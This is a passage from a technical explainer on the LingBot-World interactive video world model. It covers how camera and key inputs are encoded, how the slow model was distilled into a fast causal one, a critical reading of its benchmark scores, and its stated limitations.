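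Robbyant made the change because the high-noise steps determine the scene's overall structure, which is harder to preserve over a minute than over five seconds. There is probably a second reason. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same courtyard with different random noise, so a network can compare them to make out the columns. A longer clip may offer more views to compare, in which case it takes more noise to hide the layout and train the network to construct it.

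### Starting from a picture or a video

Robbyant trained the model jointly to generate video from a single image and to continue an existing video. A photograph of a car doesn't show whether it is parked or moving at 50 kilometres per hour, so the model has to choose a plausible motion. A few earlier frames show the car's speed and direction, which the continuation should match.

The two tasks give the same network different amounts of history. The first lets a user create a world from a picture. The second lets the model extend an existing world. It also prepares the network for live generation, where every new chunk continues earlier ones.

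### Describing the camera to the network

At this point the model could generate longer, steadier videos, but it had no layers for controls. Robbyant next had to turn camera movements and key presses into numbers the network could use. A camera's position and rotation are already numbers, but in *CameraCtrl*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue against feeding them directly to a video model. Position values have no fixed range, unlike rotation values, and a network has trouble relating a few numbers for the whole camera to individual pixels.

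They used Plücker embeddings instead, and so does Robbyant. A Plücker embedding gives each pixel six numbers that describe its line of sight, the imaginary ray from the camera through that pixel into the scene. *Taming Camera-Controlled Video Generation with Verifiable Geometry Reward* (2025) sets out the calculation:

d = R K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ, scaled to a length of 1

p = (o × d, d)

Here u and v are the pixel's column and row, K is a matrix that describes the lens, R is the camera's rotation, and d is the resulting direction of the ray. The camera's position is o, and × is the cross product, which combines two sets of three coordinates into a third set.

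In this example, the picture is 832 pixels wide and 480 high, with its centre at column 416 and row 240. The focal length is 416 pixels, which gives a 90-degree horizontal view. The three axes point right, down and forward. The camera faces forward from two units to the right of the origin, so o is (2, 0, 0).

The pixel at column 728 and row 240 is to the right of the centre. Its horizontal offset is (728 − 416) / 416 = 0.75 and its vertical offset is 0, so its ray points along (0.75, 0, 1). Dividing by the length of 1.25 gives d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is mostly forward and partly to the right. The cross product o × d is (0, −1.6, 0), so the pixel's six coordinates are (0, −1.6, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.8).

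The last three numbers give the direction, but a camera elsewhere in the courtyard could look in the same direction. The first three tell the two apart. As Sitzmann, Rezchikov and colleagues (2021), in *Light Field Networks*, explain, their combined length is the distance between the ray's line and the origin, which is 1.6 units here. The same pixel gets different numbers when the camera moves or turns:

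| Camera | First three coordinates | Last three coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position, facing forward | (0, −1.6, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| One unit further forward | (0, −1, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Starting position, after a 90-degree right turn | (0, 1.2, 0) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |

A step forward changes only the first three numbers, while a turn changes the direction as well. Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces a map with the same layout as the picture, so the network receives each pixel's line of sight at that pixel's position. The map doesn't show what each ray will hit, so the network still has to infer from the picture whether there is a wall two metres ahead or an open courtyard.

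### Adding the keys

Robbyant encodes the keys as a multi-hot vector, a list with one entry per key that is 1 if the player is pressing the key and 0 otherwise. If the order is W, A, S, D, then pressing W and D together gives (1, 0, 0, 1). A "one-hot" vector allows only a single 1, so it couldn't represent this combination. Robbyant attaches the key vector to the six camera coordinates, which would make ten numbers per position if the model used only these four keys.

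In Robbyant's technical report, Plücker embeddings encode camera rotation and multi-hot vectors encode keyboard input. But of the published models, Base (Cam) and Fast take only a camera path, so *WorldRoamBench* had to convert its movement and viewing commands into sequences of camera positions to test Fast.

A camera path can describe a walk through the temple, but it can't distinguish opening a door from standing in front of it. Although Robbyant recorded players opening doors, picking up objects and fighting, it says the model mainly handles navigation and lists the limited range of actions as a weakness. Training on video of such events may help the model draw them, but a player also needs an input that triggers them.

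### How the controls steer the picture

The numbers enter the network through adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN. Standard layer normalisation takes the internal values for one position in the video and rescales them to a common range, which keeps training stable. The adaptive version then adjusts them according to an outside signal. *One-Way Coupling via Patchwise Adaptive Normalization in Transformer Surrogates* (2026) gives the formula:

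AdaLN(h, c) = (1 + γ(c)) ⊙ LayerNorm(h) + β(c)

Here, h stands for the internal values and c for the outside signal, which is the encoded camera and keys. Small trained layers turn c into a scale γ and a shift β, and ⊙ means that each value is multiplied separately. For a normalised value of 0.5, a scale of 0.4 and a shift of 0.1, the result is (1 + 0.4) × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8. A different camera movement would produce a different scale and shift, which would change the values passed to the rest of the network.

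*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) had used this method to give image generators the noise level and the type of object to draw. In its tests, the best version started training with each block passing its input through unchanged. This version outperformed two alternatives, including cross-attention, the usual way of adding text, and required almost no extra computation. The tests used single images with fixed labels, so they show that the method is efficient but not that it is the best way to follow a moving camera.

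Each block of LingBot-World first applies self-attention, which passes information between positions in the video. The AdaLN layer then applies the controls, and cross-attention adds the text. Because every block repeats this sequence, the network combines the earlier view of the courtyard, the requested movement and the written description many times during each denoising step.

The formula also suits a network that already works well. When γ and β are both 0, it reduces to plain layer normalisation, so new control layers can start with no effect and gradually gain influence. Robbyant doesn't say whether it started γ and β at 0, but it says it chose AdaLN to protect the existing network.

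### Why Robbyant froze the main network

During the training on actions, Robbyant froze the main network's weights, leaving them unchanged, and trained only the new layers that encode the controls and produce the scales and shifts. Much of the footage with accurate action labels comes from games or Unreal Engine. Retraining all the weights on this narrower material might have made the model lose some of its ability to draw realistic scenes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

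Freezing also lets the main network retain what it learned about courtyards, lighting and one-minute loops while the new layers learn how a requested movement should change the picture. CameraCtrl took a similar approach in 2024, training a camera module while leaving the original video generator unchanged. Its developers found that the module tended to pick up the look of its training footage when it also received features from the image, so they gave it only the Plücker embeddings. They also preferred videos of real homes to computer-generated objects, partly because the rendered objects looked too different from the generator's original training data.

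Those results support Robbyant's caution about game footage, but they come from a smaller and older type of video model. Freezing the main network also has a drawback, because the control layers can steer it towards movements it can already generate but are less able to add new ones. This matters little for a pan to the left, which is common in videos, but more for an action such as picking up one particular cup from a crowded table. Robbyant says this task is difficult for the model, but attributes the problem to a lack of precise information about individual objects.

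### What Robbyant left out

The project page, the guide and the technical report don't give the number of hours or clips of video Robbyant used. On the project page, Robbyant refers to "massive-scale" gaming environments and calls game engines "infinite data generators". Robbyant doesn't name the games or give the proportions of real, game and synthetic footage. Skywork had published the hours of each for Matrix-Game 2.0.

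Robbyant also doesn't report the number of GPUs or the training time, so outsiders can't calculate what Base cost to train. It names the techniques that spread the work across GPUs and reports that they scale well, but gives no measurements. Anyone repeating the curriculum would also have to guess the intermediate clip lengths between five and 60 seconds, the time spent on each, and the flow-shift values.

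The most serious gap in the technical report is the lack of ablations for Base, experiments that remove one ingredient and measure what changes. Robbyant could have trained one version without looped paths, another without scene-static captions, and a third with the main network unfrozen. The report gives reasonable explanations of why each choice should help, and earlier work supports some of them, but they don't show how much each choice contributed. A team with a limited budget can't tell from them whether to spend it on recording more loops or on training with longer clips.

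## How the model was made fast enough to play

LingBot-World-Base can generate a minute-long walk through the temple courtyard, but users can't steer the walk during generation. The model is bidirectional, so it needs the whole camera path in advance and finishes all the frames at once. It also needs many denoising steps, each of which runs a 14-billion-parameter network over the entire clip. The example commands for key-press control in Robbyant's guide use 20 steps.

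Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, measured the same problem in another video generator. That generator took 219 seconds to make a 128-frame video, and the viewer saw nothing until the end. They converted it into a causal student that used four denoising steps instead of 50. The student showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then produced about 9.4 frames per second. Robbyant's conversion builds on this method, known as CausVid.

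Faster hardware would shorten Base's wait, but Base would still need the key presses in advance. Since Base can also continue an existing video, a program could in principle request less than a second of video at a time and add the latest key press to each request. But it would have to process the earlier frames again at every denoising step of every request, because it couldn't rely on a key-value cache. NVIDIA's *Autoregressive Video Gen* explains that new frames in a bidirectional network change the internal values for old frames, so the stored values go out of date.

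Robbyant therefore turned Base into a causal model, LingBot-World-Fast. It first changed the attention pattern and retrained the network on recorded video, then trained it on its own output with Base as the standard of comparison.

### Block causal attention

Suppose the camera approaches the painted screens in chunk 1, pans left to the statue in chunk 2 and turns to the red doors in chunk 3. Block causal attention applies a mask that allows some connections between chunks and blocks others:

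| | Draws on chunk 1 | Draws on chunk 2 | Draws on chunk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chunk 1 (screens)** | yes | no | no |
| **Chunk 2 (statue)** | yes | yes | no |
| **Chunk 3 (doors)** | yes | yes | yes |

In Base, all nine cells would be "yes". With the mask, frames within a chunk still depend on one another in both directions, so the statue's position can stay consistent across the frames of the pan. But chunk 2 no longer depends on chunk 3, so the program can show the statue before the player has decided to turn to the doors.

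The mask alone removes three of the nine blocks of computation here, and in a long video the share approaches half. The larger saving comes from finished chunks no longer changing. For each position in the video, an attention layer computes a key, which other positions use to find relevant information, and a value, which holds the information itself. The program computes these once for a finished chunk and stores them, so it does new work only for the chunk in progress.

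The stored numbers take up a lot of memory. At 480 by 832 pixels, each latent frame has 1,560 positions in the CausVid settings for Wan that LightX2V's *Autoregressive Distillation* lists. Wan's 14-billion-parameter network has 40 blocks and describes each position with 5,120 numbers. At two bytes per number, the calculation for one latent frame is:

2 (key and value) × 40 × 1,560 × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.28 gigabytes

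A latent frame covers about four video frames, or a quarter of a second, so a full minute of history would take roughly 307 gigabytes.

A rolling cache avoids this by discarding old entries, and Robbyant used one in training. NVIDIA's software for running Robbyant's Fast model offers either the full cache or a window of 15 with a "sink" of 3, a set of early entries that the program never discards. If these numbers count latent frames, the window covers less than four seconds, and the whole cache needs about 23 gigabytes. The model can always use the opening view of the courtyard when it generates later chunks, but not a statue that appeared after the opening and has since left the window.

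Robbyant instead trained version 2.0 causally from the start. *HelloWorld* (2026), a report on a driving model that also became causal early, points out that the benefits of Robbyant's complete recipe don't show that an early switch is better than a comparable late one.

### One expert instead of two

Base switches between a high-noise and a low-noise expert during denoising. Robbyant used only one network for the student, which simplifies training and live generation, and started it from the high-noise expert. *Advancing Open-source World Models* reports that this expert followed actions better after the conversion than the low-noise one, but gives no scores. Robbyant had also already trained it on clips of many lengths, and says this made the change of attention more stable.

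This choice creates a problem, because the high-noise expert had trained only on very noisy video, while a live model constantly works with clean video. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) describes the usual procedure. After finishing a chunk, the program runs the clean result through the same network again and stores the keys and values from that pass. A network that had never handled clean latents could store poor representations of the past, and every later chunk would depend on them. Robbyant therefore added training examples with no noise.

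### A separate noise level for each chunk

In ordinary diffusion training, all frames of a clip have the same noise level. In live generation, the past frames are already clean when the next chunk starts as pure noise. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) trained models with an independent noise level for each element of a sequence. Robbyant sets the noise level separately for each chunk.

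In one training example, the screens in chunk 1 might be clean, the statue in chunk 2 almost pure noise, and the doors in chunk 3 somewhere in between. The student has to draw the statue from a clean view of the screens, as it would in play. It also has to draw the doors after a nearly unreadable chunk, which gives it some training on unreliable history.

The loss for this stage is:

L = E ‖ G_θ(x_t, t, a) − x_0 ‖²

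Here x_0 is the clean recorded video, x_t is the same video with noise at level t, and a is the action. The student network G_θ, with weights θ, estimates the clean video. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the recording, averaged over training videos and a small set of noise levels, t₁ to t_m. Robbyant chose levels that span the denoising process and used them again as targets in the later distillation, so the student doesn't spend training time on levels it will skip.

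Flow-matching models such as Wan2.2 estimate the direction from noise to video rather than the clean video, but either estimate can be computed from the other. The noisy video is a blend of clean video z₀ and noise z₁, z(k) = (1 − k) z₀ + k z₁, so adding k times the direction z₀ − z₁ gives z₀.

For a clean example, t is 0 and x_t already equals x_0, so the network could reach zero error by copying its input. The example is still useful because the network has to carry clean latents through all its layers and use the result for later chunks in the same clip.

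Squared error works better for training a slow generator than a fast one. When heavy noise obscures the statue, its head could be turned slightly left or slightly right, and the estimate with the lowest average error is a blurred mixture of the two. A model can gradually settle on one version over 50 steps, but it has few chances to do so in four. *ABot-World-0* (2026) and *WorldLine* (2026) address this with an intermediate stage in which the student learns to denoise in a few steps before distribution matching begins. Robbyant's report doesn't describe such a stage.

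After this first conversion, the student produced plausible video and followed actions, but its videos drifted badly once they ran past the length of the training sequences.

### Practising on its own output

Until this point, the student had trained on past frames taken from recordings, sometimes with noise added. During play, the past frames are the student's own, and they contain errors that no recording has, such as a column that has become slightly too thick. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the remedy that Robbyant adopted under the name self-rollout.

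In self-rollout training, the student generates chunk 1 from noise and caches its keys and values. It generates each later chunk from the cached history, then adds that chunk's keys and values to the cache. If a column in the scene becomes too thick in chunk 2, the student has to generate chunk 3 from a history that contains the error. Copying the error keeps the loss high, and the student can lower it by returning the column to its normal width.

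Computing the weight changes for a long rollout takes a lot of memory. Backpropagation works backwards through the computation to calculate how each weight affected the loss, and it needs the intermediate results of every layer. With chunks of 12 frames and four denoising steps each, a one-minute rollout would involve 320 passes through a 14-billion-parameter network. *LiveAnimate* (2026), which presents a model for animating people, describes a workaround for the same memory demand. Its developers generate the whole video without keeping the intermediate results, then recompute one block at a time and free the memory before the next.

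Robbyant backpropagates through only the last K generation steps. Earlier chunks still influence the picture through the cache, but training treats them as fixed. Robbyant doesn't publish K or the length of the rollouts.

This saves memory but limits what the student can learn. Suppose a faint green tint enters the courtyard in chunk 5 and becomes obvious in chunk 30. If the last K steps cover only a chunk or two, training can teach the student to make chunk 30 less green when the earlier chunks are tinted, but it can't correct the original mistake in chunk 5. The student would learn to avoid that mistake only from rollouts in which chunk 5 fell within the last K steps, when the tint was still faint.

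Self-rollout also doesn't remove every source of drift. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that researchers have seen colour shifts and blur even in models trained without this mismatch.

### Comparing the student with its teacher

A self-generated video has no correct version to compare it with. The student starts from random noise and may put a lantern where the recorded courtyard has a window. Squared error against the recording would penalise the lantern even if the courtyard looked perfectly good. Robbyant therefore combined self-rollout with distribution matching distillation (DMD), which compares the range of videos the student tends to make with the range its teacher does.

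DMD works with scores. The score of a noisy video is the direction in which small changes to its numbers would raise its probability fastest. A diffusion model can estimate this direction because it has learned how to move from noise towards likely videos. Robbyant uses two networks for this, both of which start as copies of Base with its two experts:

- The real score network, s_real, stays fixed. It estimates how to change a video so that it becomes more probable under Base.
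- The fake score network, s_fake, keeps training on the student's latest videos. It estimates how to change a video so that it becomes more typical of the student.

The gradient combines them:

∇_θ E[ D_KL( p_θ,t ‖ p_data,t ) ] = −E[ ( s_real(x̂_t, t, a) − s_fake(x̂_t, t, a) ) ∂x̂/∂θ ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the student's distribution, p_θ,t, differs from the target distribution, p_data,t. The student's video is x̂, and x̂_t is that video with noise added at level t. The last factor, ∂x̂/∂θ, is how the video changes with the weights. Training moves the weights against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign, so the student's videos move in the direction s_real − s_fake. They become more like Base's videos and less like whatever the student currently overproduces.

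A simplified calculation using only brightness shows why both scores are necessary. Suppose brightness follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 in Base's videos and 0.6 in the student's, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. A bell curve's score at a given brightness is the mean minus that brightness, divided by the variance, which is 0.01 here.

| Brightness of a student video | s_real | s_fake | s_real − s_fake |
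|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 0.6 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.7 | −20 | −10 | −10 |

The difference is −10 in every row, so all the videos become darker together and the student's curve moves towards Base's. Once the curves coincide, the two scores cancel and the push stops. With s_real alone, the videos at 0.6 and 0.7 would move towards 0.5 while the one at 0.5 stayed put, until every courtyard had the same brightness.

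The added noise is also necessary. Early in training, a student video may look so wrong that Base gives it almost no probability, which leaves no useful direction for correcting it. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023), which introduced the method for images, explains that noise spreads both distributions out until they overlap, and that diffusion models estimate scores only for noisy samples.

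The program uses the score difference to compute a slightly improved version of each student video. It holds this version fixed and trains the student to reduce the squared distance between its own video and the improved one. The program updates the fake score network several times for each student update, because an outdated s_fake would reflect faults that the student no longer has.

The action a appears in both scores, so if the player's path pans left and the student's video goes straight on, the video is improbable under Base for that path, however good it looks. This is how the student can keep the controls that Base learned. Base is also still bidirectional, so it can use the end of a stretch of video to assess the beginning, which the student can't do while generating.

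Training the student takes far more computing resources than running it. The student has 14 billion parameters, and the two score networks have about 28 billion each, for a total of around 70 billion. Only one expert in each score network is active at a given noise level, but the training system still has to store all the experts, along with the student's rollouts.

### Why Robbyant went back to real video

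After DMD, the student's videos were often still visibly worse than Base's. Robbyant says this is partly because the student never inherited the low-noise expert's skill with fine detail, can't use future frames, and has only a few denoising steps. Robbyant thinks it matters more that neither Base nor the student learns directly from recorded video during DMD.

The gradient formula obscures this because Robbyant labels the target "data", although s_real comes from Base. If Base draws the cracks in the courtyard's stone too smoothly, DMD won't correct a student that does the same, since the student already matches its teacher.

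Robbyant added an adversarial loss to push the student toward realistic video. It trains a discriminator to distinguish recorded videos from generated ones, while the student trains to make videos that the discriminator classifies as recordings. Real stone has sharper cracks than the student's smooth stone, so the discriminator can use that difference to identify generated videos. The student can then reduce its loss by drawing sharper cracks, even if Base never did. As the student improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

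Robbyant built the discriminator by attaching a small classification head to the fake score network. It doesn't need a large network of its own because the fake score network's internal values already describe what the student's videos look like. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) describes the same arrangement in earlier image generators. The discriminator's loss changes only the head, and the rest of the fake score network trains only on denoising. Otherwise the network might become better at spotting fakes and worse at estimating scores, which would distort the DMD gradient.

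Robbyant doesn't say which videos it used as "real" examples. If they came from its general training collection, some were game recordings or Unreal Engine renders, and a student could learn to imitate a game's lighting convincingly. The discriminator also scores appearance, so it might not penalise a door that changed colour between two visits, as long as each view looked natural and the change happened out of sight.

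Robbyant reports that the adversarial loss substantially improved image quality without harming control or consistency. It doesn't compare versions with and without the loss, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also doesn't report comparisons for self-rollout or different values of K, so the size of their effects is unknown too.

### What a chunk means for the player

SGLang, an open-source project that makes software for serving AI models, lists a default of four denoising steps per chunk in its documentation for Robbyant's Fast model. The technical report doesn't give the number. The server applies new camera commands between chunks, so chunk length affects how soon the player sees a turn begin.

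Robbyant hasn't published that length either. In the CausVid settings for Wan, LightX2V uses three latent frames per chunk, and at four video frames each that makes 12. Assuming Fast does the same, the calculation is:

12 frames ÷ 16 frames per second = 0.75 seconds

If the server only just keeps up with playback, it takes 0.75 seconds to make each 0.75-second chunk. A player who presses the left arrow just before the server starts a chunk sees the turn 0.75 seconds later, but one who presses it just after the start has to wait for that chunk and the next, which takes nearly 1.5 seconds. The average wait would be a little over 1.1 seconds, plus any delay from decoding or the network.

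A faster server could start each chunk later and still finish on time. To show every key press within one second, it would have to generate a 12-frame chunk in 0.25 seconds or less, three times the speed of playback. Robbyant's claim of a delay under one second therefore implies a shorter chunk, generation faster than the published 16 frames per second, or a measurement that leaves out the key presses with the longest delays.

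The decoder can also add delay. In the supplement to *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (2025), Yin and colleagues report that their decoder needed five latent frames before it could produce any pixels. They expected a decoder that handles one frame at a time to cut latency by another factor of ten.

The time limit also explains why Robbyant had to cut the number of steps so sharply. If Fast makes four denoising passes and one more to fill the cache, each pass can take at most 0.15 seconds. With 20 denoising passes instead of four, the limit for each pass would be about 0.036 seconds. Shorter chunks would let the program respond sooner, but it would need the same number of passes to produce fewer frames, and fewer frames could correct one another within a chunk.

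At the same settings, a ten-minute video has 9,600 frames in 800 chunks, compared with 80 chunks in the longest clips used to train Base. The rolling window makes this length possible because the student handles no more history in minute nine than in minute one. But by minute nine, the frames in the window come after hundreds of rounds of generation, each building on the last. If each chunk came out 0.1% brighter than the one before and nothing corrected it, the courtyard would be 8% brighter after one minute and more than twice as bright after ten.

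## What Robbyant's own tests showed in January 2026

Minute-by-minute scores would reveal a gradual brightening of that kind, but Robbyant published no such scores in January. *Advancing Open-source World Models* contains one table of quality measurements, based on 100 generated videos, each longer than 30 seconds. Robbyant gave only selected examples of the model's memory and of longer videos.

### Six scores from VBench

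Robbyant scored the videos with VBench, a set of automatic measures for generated video. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) divides video quality into 16 measures, because a single score can make a model's weaknesses hard to see, and checks each measure against human viewers' preferences. Robbyant reported six of the 16, each scored from 0 to 1. Higher is always better, so a high flickering score means little flicker.

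| Measure | How VBench calculates it | LingBot-World | Yume 1.5 | HY-World 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | A network rates each frame for blur, noise and overexposure | 0.6683 | 0.5838 | 0.6512 |
| Aesthetic quality | A network predicts how beautiful people would find each frame | 0.5660 | 0.5185 | 0.5487 |
| Dynamic degree | The share of videos that contain clear motion | 0.8857 | 0.7612 | 0.7217 |
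| Motion smoothness | A program removes every other frame, guesses it from its neighbours and compares the guess with the original | 0.9895 | 0.9709 | 0.9897 |
| Temporal flickering | The average change in pixel values from one frame to the next | 0.9648 | 0.9545 | 0.9773 |
| Overall consistency | A network estimates how well the video matches its text prompt | 0.2178 | 0.1994 | 0.2016 |

LingBot-World had the best score on four measures. HY-World 1.5 led on flicker by 0.0125 and on smoothness by 0.0002, which is too little to matter.

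The name "overall consistency" is misleading here, because the score reflects how well a video matches its prompt. A courtyard whose doors changed colour halfway through could still score well if it looked like the one in the prompt. Scores tend to be low, and the best of the four generators that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 reached 0.264 on their prompts, so LingBot-World's 0.2178 doesn't mean it followed only a fifth of the text.

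The largest lead is in dynamic degree, which Robbyant takes as evidence of richer scene changes and more complex motion, but the measure only classes each video as static or moving. A program estimates how far each part of the picture shifts between consecutive frames, averages the largest 5% of the shifts, and checks the result against a threshold. A camera moving through an empty courtyard counts as motion, and so would a visual error such as a statue melting. Once a video has passed the threshold, more complicated motion adds nothing to the score. In the 2023 tests, a generator called VideoCrafter scored 0.897 on short clips, slightly above LingBot-World's figure, and came last on all four measures of steadiness over time.

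LingBot-World's motion score is more impressive given its smoothness. Huang and colleagues found that nearly static videos score well on smoothness and flicker because little in them can go wrong. LingBot-World's videos had more motion than HY-World 1.5's and were nearly as smooth.

LingBot-World's weaker flicker score may be partly an effect of the test. VBench is meant to score flicker only on videos without apparent motion, because any movement also changes the pixels. Robbyant doesn't mention excluding videos with motion, which would have left few to score. The score is (255 − average change) / 255, so LingBot-World's pixels changed by an average of about 9.0 per frame and HY-World 1.5's by about 5.8, on a scale from 0 to 255. LingBot-World plays at 16 frames per second and HY-World 1.5 at 24, so during the same pan, LingBot-World's view turns 1.5 times as far between frames. Unless Robbyant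 converted the videos to a common frame rate, this could account for much of the difference in scores.

Robbyant gives no margins of error and doesn't make clear whether it generated 100 videos with each model or 100 in all. The published scores aren't whole percentages, such as 0.88 or 0.89, so they can't be simple proportions of 100 videos. Perhaps Robbyant cut the videos into shorter clips before scoring them. If dynamic degree were a simple proportion of 100 videos per model, the standard error of LingBot-World's 12-point lead over Yume 1.5 would be about 5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 33 videos per model, it would be about 9 points, and chance could easily explain the lead.

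LingBot-World had smaller leads in picture quality. It beat HY-World 1.5 by 1.7 points out of 100 on imaging quality and by 0.17 points on the ten-point scale that underlies the aesthetic quality score.

### Which LingBot-World?

Robbyant labels its model "Ours" in the table and doesn't say in the text whether it tested Base or Fast. If it tested Base, it compared its slow model with two four-step rivals, whereas testing Fast would have made the comparison more even. Robbyant calls the loss of quality from Base to Fast "perceptually marginal" but doesn't score them separately, so readers can't tell how much of the lead a player would see in a live session.

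The length of the videos also suited LingBot-World, which Robbyant had trained on clips of up to 60 seconds. Sun and colleagues said that HY-World 1.5 still had difficulty with videos longer than about 30 seconds, and every video in the test was at or beyond that limit. It is reasonable to test a model for long sessions on long videos, but the result may not hold for ten-second clips.

Averaging over a whole video also hides any decline in quality during it. An imaging score that fell steadily from 0.77 to 0.57 would have the same average as one that stayed at 0.67. Separate scores for each segment, like those in *Yume-1.5* (Mao et al., 2025), would have shown how well LingBot-World resisted drift.

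### Controls and return visits

None of the six measures depends on whether the model responded correctly to the player's controls. If someone presses the left arrow and the view turns right, the video can still be sharp, smooth and faithful to its prompt.

The developers of both rival models had tested control in December. Mao and colleagues checked whether videos followed the requested walking directions and camera movements. Sun and colleagues estimated the camera's rotation from each generated video and calculated how far it was from the requested rotation:

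rotation error = arccos( (trace(R_gen R_reqᵀ) − 1) / 2 )

R_gen is the estimated rotation, R_req is the requested one, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The error is the angle between the two rotations, so it is 0 when they match. HY-World 1.5 had an average error of 0.031 in 61-frame clips and 0.332 in clips of at least 250 frames. If these values are in radians, they equal about 2 and 19 degrees. Sun and colleagues estimated the rotations with ViPE, the program that Robbyant used to copy camera paths from Genie 3 videos, so Robbyant could have run the same check.

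The VBench scores also don't show whether a place looked the same when the camera returned to it. Sun and colleagues had tested this by sending the camera out and back along the same path. Two other VBench measures, subject consistency and background consistency, come somewhat closer to testing it than the six Robbyant chose, because they compare each frame with the first frame and the one just before it. Mao and colleagues reported both for Yume 1.5, but Robbyant left them out. There is a good argument for omitting them, because the background should change when someone walks from a courtyard into the street, and a model that kept the camera in the courtyard would score best. But Robbyant didn't replace them with a test of return visits.

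The comparison also includes no closed model, so it can't support the claim of parity with Genie 3.

### Stonehenge, a bridge and a car

Robbyant's main evidence of memory is a figure with five sequences of frames. In three of them, landmarks such as a statue and Stonehenge keep their structure after up to 60 seconds out of view. In another, a distant bridge appears much closer after the camera moves forward and returns to its frontal view. In the last, a car drives out of the picture and reappears further down the road. On its project page, Robbyant also shows a cat that keeps moving while the camera points elsewhere.

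The longest clips in the model's main training lasted 60 seconds, so a video in which a landmark disappears for that long and comes back must be longer than any of them. Robbyant also achieved this without storing a 3D model of the scene.

Stonehenge is an easy landmark to redraw, however. The training data probably included many pictures of it, and if the text prompt names it, every block of the network receives that information. The model might draw a convincing Stonehenge without using the earlier frames. An ordinary wall with three posters in a particular order would be a harder test, because only the earlier frames would show the order.

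The bridge is better evidence, because a model that simply copied the old picture would have drawn it at its old size. To draw it larger, the model had to combine the earlier view with the camera's movement. Robbyant could also have measured whether the new size was correct. A bridge 200 metres away should look twice as wide after the camera has moved 100 metres towards it, and a model that had only learned to make things somewhat bigger would often get the size wrong.

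For the car, the model also had to account for movement while the car was out of view. Road footage often shows cars driving away from the camera, so the model could have placed this car further along without using its speed. A single plausible reappearance can't show whether the model moved the car the right distance. Robbyant could have repeated the scene with a slow car, a fast car and a parked one, and varied how long each stayed out of view. A car moving at 10 metres per second should be 50 metres further on after five seconds and 100 metres after ten.

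Robbyant concludes from these sequences that the model simulates the consistency of the real world "rather than just memorizing pixels". The bridge and the car are evidence against simple copying. But a network can also learn that approaching objects grow and that moving cars usually keep moving, and apply those patterns when the view returns, without tracking the car in the meantime. If Base made the clips, it may have denoised all the frames of each video together. In that case, it only had to make the car's two appearances consistent with each other, with no separate stage in which the car moved out of view.

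For someone playing in the generated world, the difference may not matter as long as the right car comes back every time. Readers can't tell from the figure whether it does, because Robbyant shows five successes and doesn't say how many attempts failed. Outside researchers later measured memory across many scenes. Robbyant also turned some videos into 3D point clouds as further evidence of consistent geometry, but a scene can have plausible geometry in one video and still change between visits in another. In July, Gao and colleagues acknowledged that places revisited in version 2.0 tend to be "regenerated rather than recalled", even when the picture stays stable.

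### The ten-minute video and the admission of drift

Robbyant says its ten-minute video keeps its visual quality and its "narrative consistency", a term it doesn't define. The text accompanying still frames from the video doesn't describe the scene, the prompt or the camera's route. The frames can show that the colours haven't saturated and that buildings still look like buildings, but not whether the video flickers or whether the model followed its controls. They can show whether a place has changed only if the camera returns to it.

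In its press release, Robbyant presented LingBot-World's long, stable videos as a solution to drift. Yet drift is one of six limitations in *Advancing Open-source World Models*, and all six qualify something that Robbyant advertised:

| Advertised in January | Limitation stated in January |
|---|---|
| Objects and places persist over minute-long videos | Memory is unstable because it depends on the context, with no dedicated store |
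| Nearly ten minutes of stable video | Scenes drift and gradually lose their original structure |
| Users can control characters and trigger events | The model mainly handles navigation and basic movements |
| Precise responses to commands | Acting on one particular object is difficult |
| A place to train robots and self-driving cars | Only one agent can act in the world |
| Public weights and code | Running the model requires enterprise GPUs |

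The one-agent limit is serious for driving. The model can draw other cars, but separate programs can't each drive one, so a developer couldn't test how two self-driving systems react to each other on the same generated street. Robbyant says on its project page that the model prevents agents from passing through solid obstacles, but it published no collision test.

The ten-minute video and the admission of drift can both be accurate, because one success doesn't show what usually happens. Suppose a video has a 20% chance of losing its structure each minute. Its chance of lasting ten minutes is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A team that made 20 such videos would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one that lasted, while a user who made a single video would probably see it fail. Robbyant hasn't published the real failure rate, which could be much higher or lower.

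The route also affects how easily viewers can notice drift. On a road that never turns back, the landscape can slowly change into something else while every frame stays sharp, and viewers have no earlier view of the same place to compare it with. A player who circles one courtyard for ten minutes would notice a missing column on the next lap. Robbyant describes drift in terms of the scene's layout, but its claim for the long video is mainly about visual quality, which can hold up even when the layout changes.

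Robbyant planned to add an explicit memory module to make long simulations more stable. It also planned to reduce drift so that generation could eventually run without a time limit.

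## Version 2.0, July 2026

Robbyant released LingBot-World 2.0 on 9 July 2026, a little over five months after the first version. The new release has no separate memory module, although Robbyant had planned one in January. It does respond in some way to each of the six limitations from the January report:

| Limitation in January | Response in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Scenes drift | Causal training from an earlier stage |
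| Memory is unstable | A cache that selects which past frames to keep |
| Mostly navigation | Attacks, spells, jumps and other actions, triggered through text |
| Hard to act on one object | Object tracking, with suggested actions for each object |
| Only one agent | An interface for several players |
| Needs enterprise GPUs | A smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters |

These responses differ a good deal in how far they go. The change in training is the most fundamental.

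### Causal from the pre-training stage

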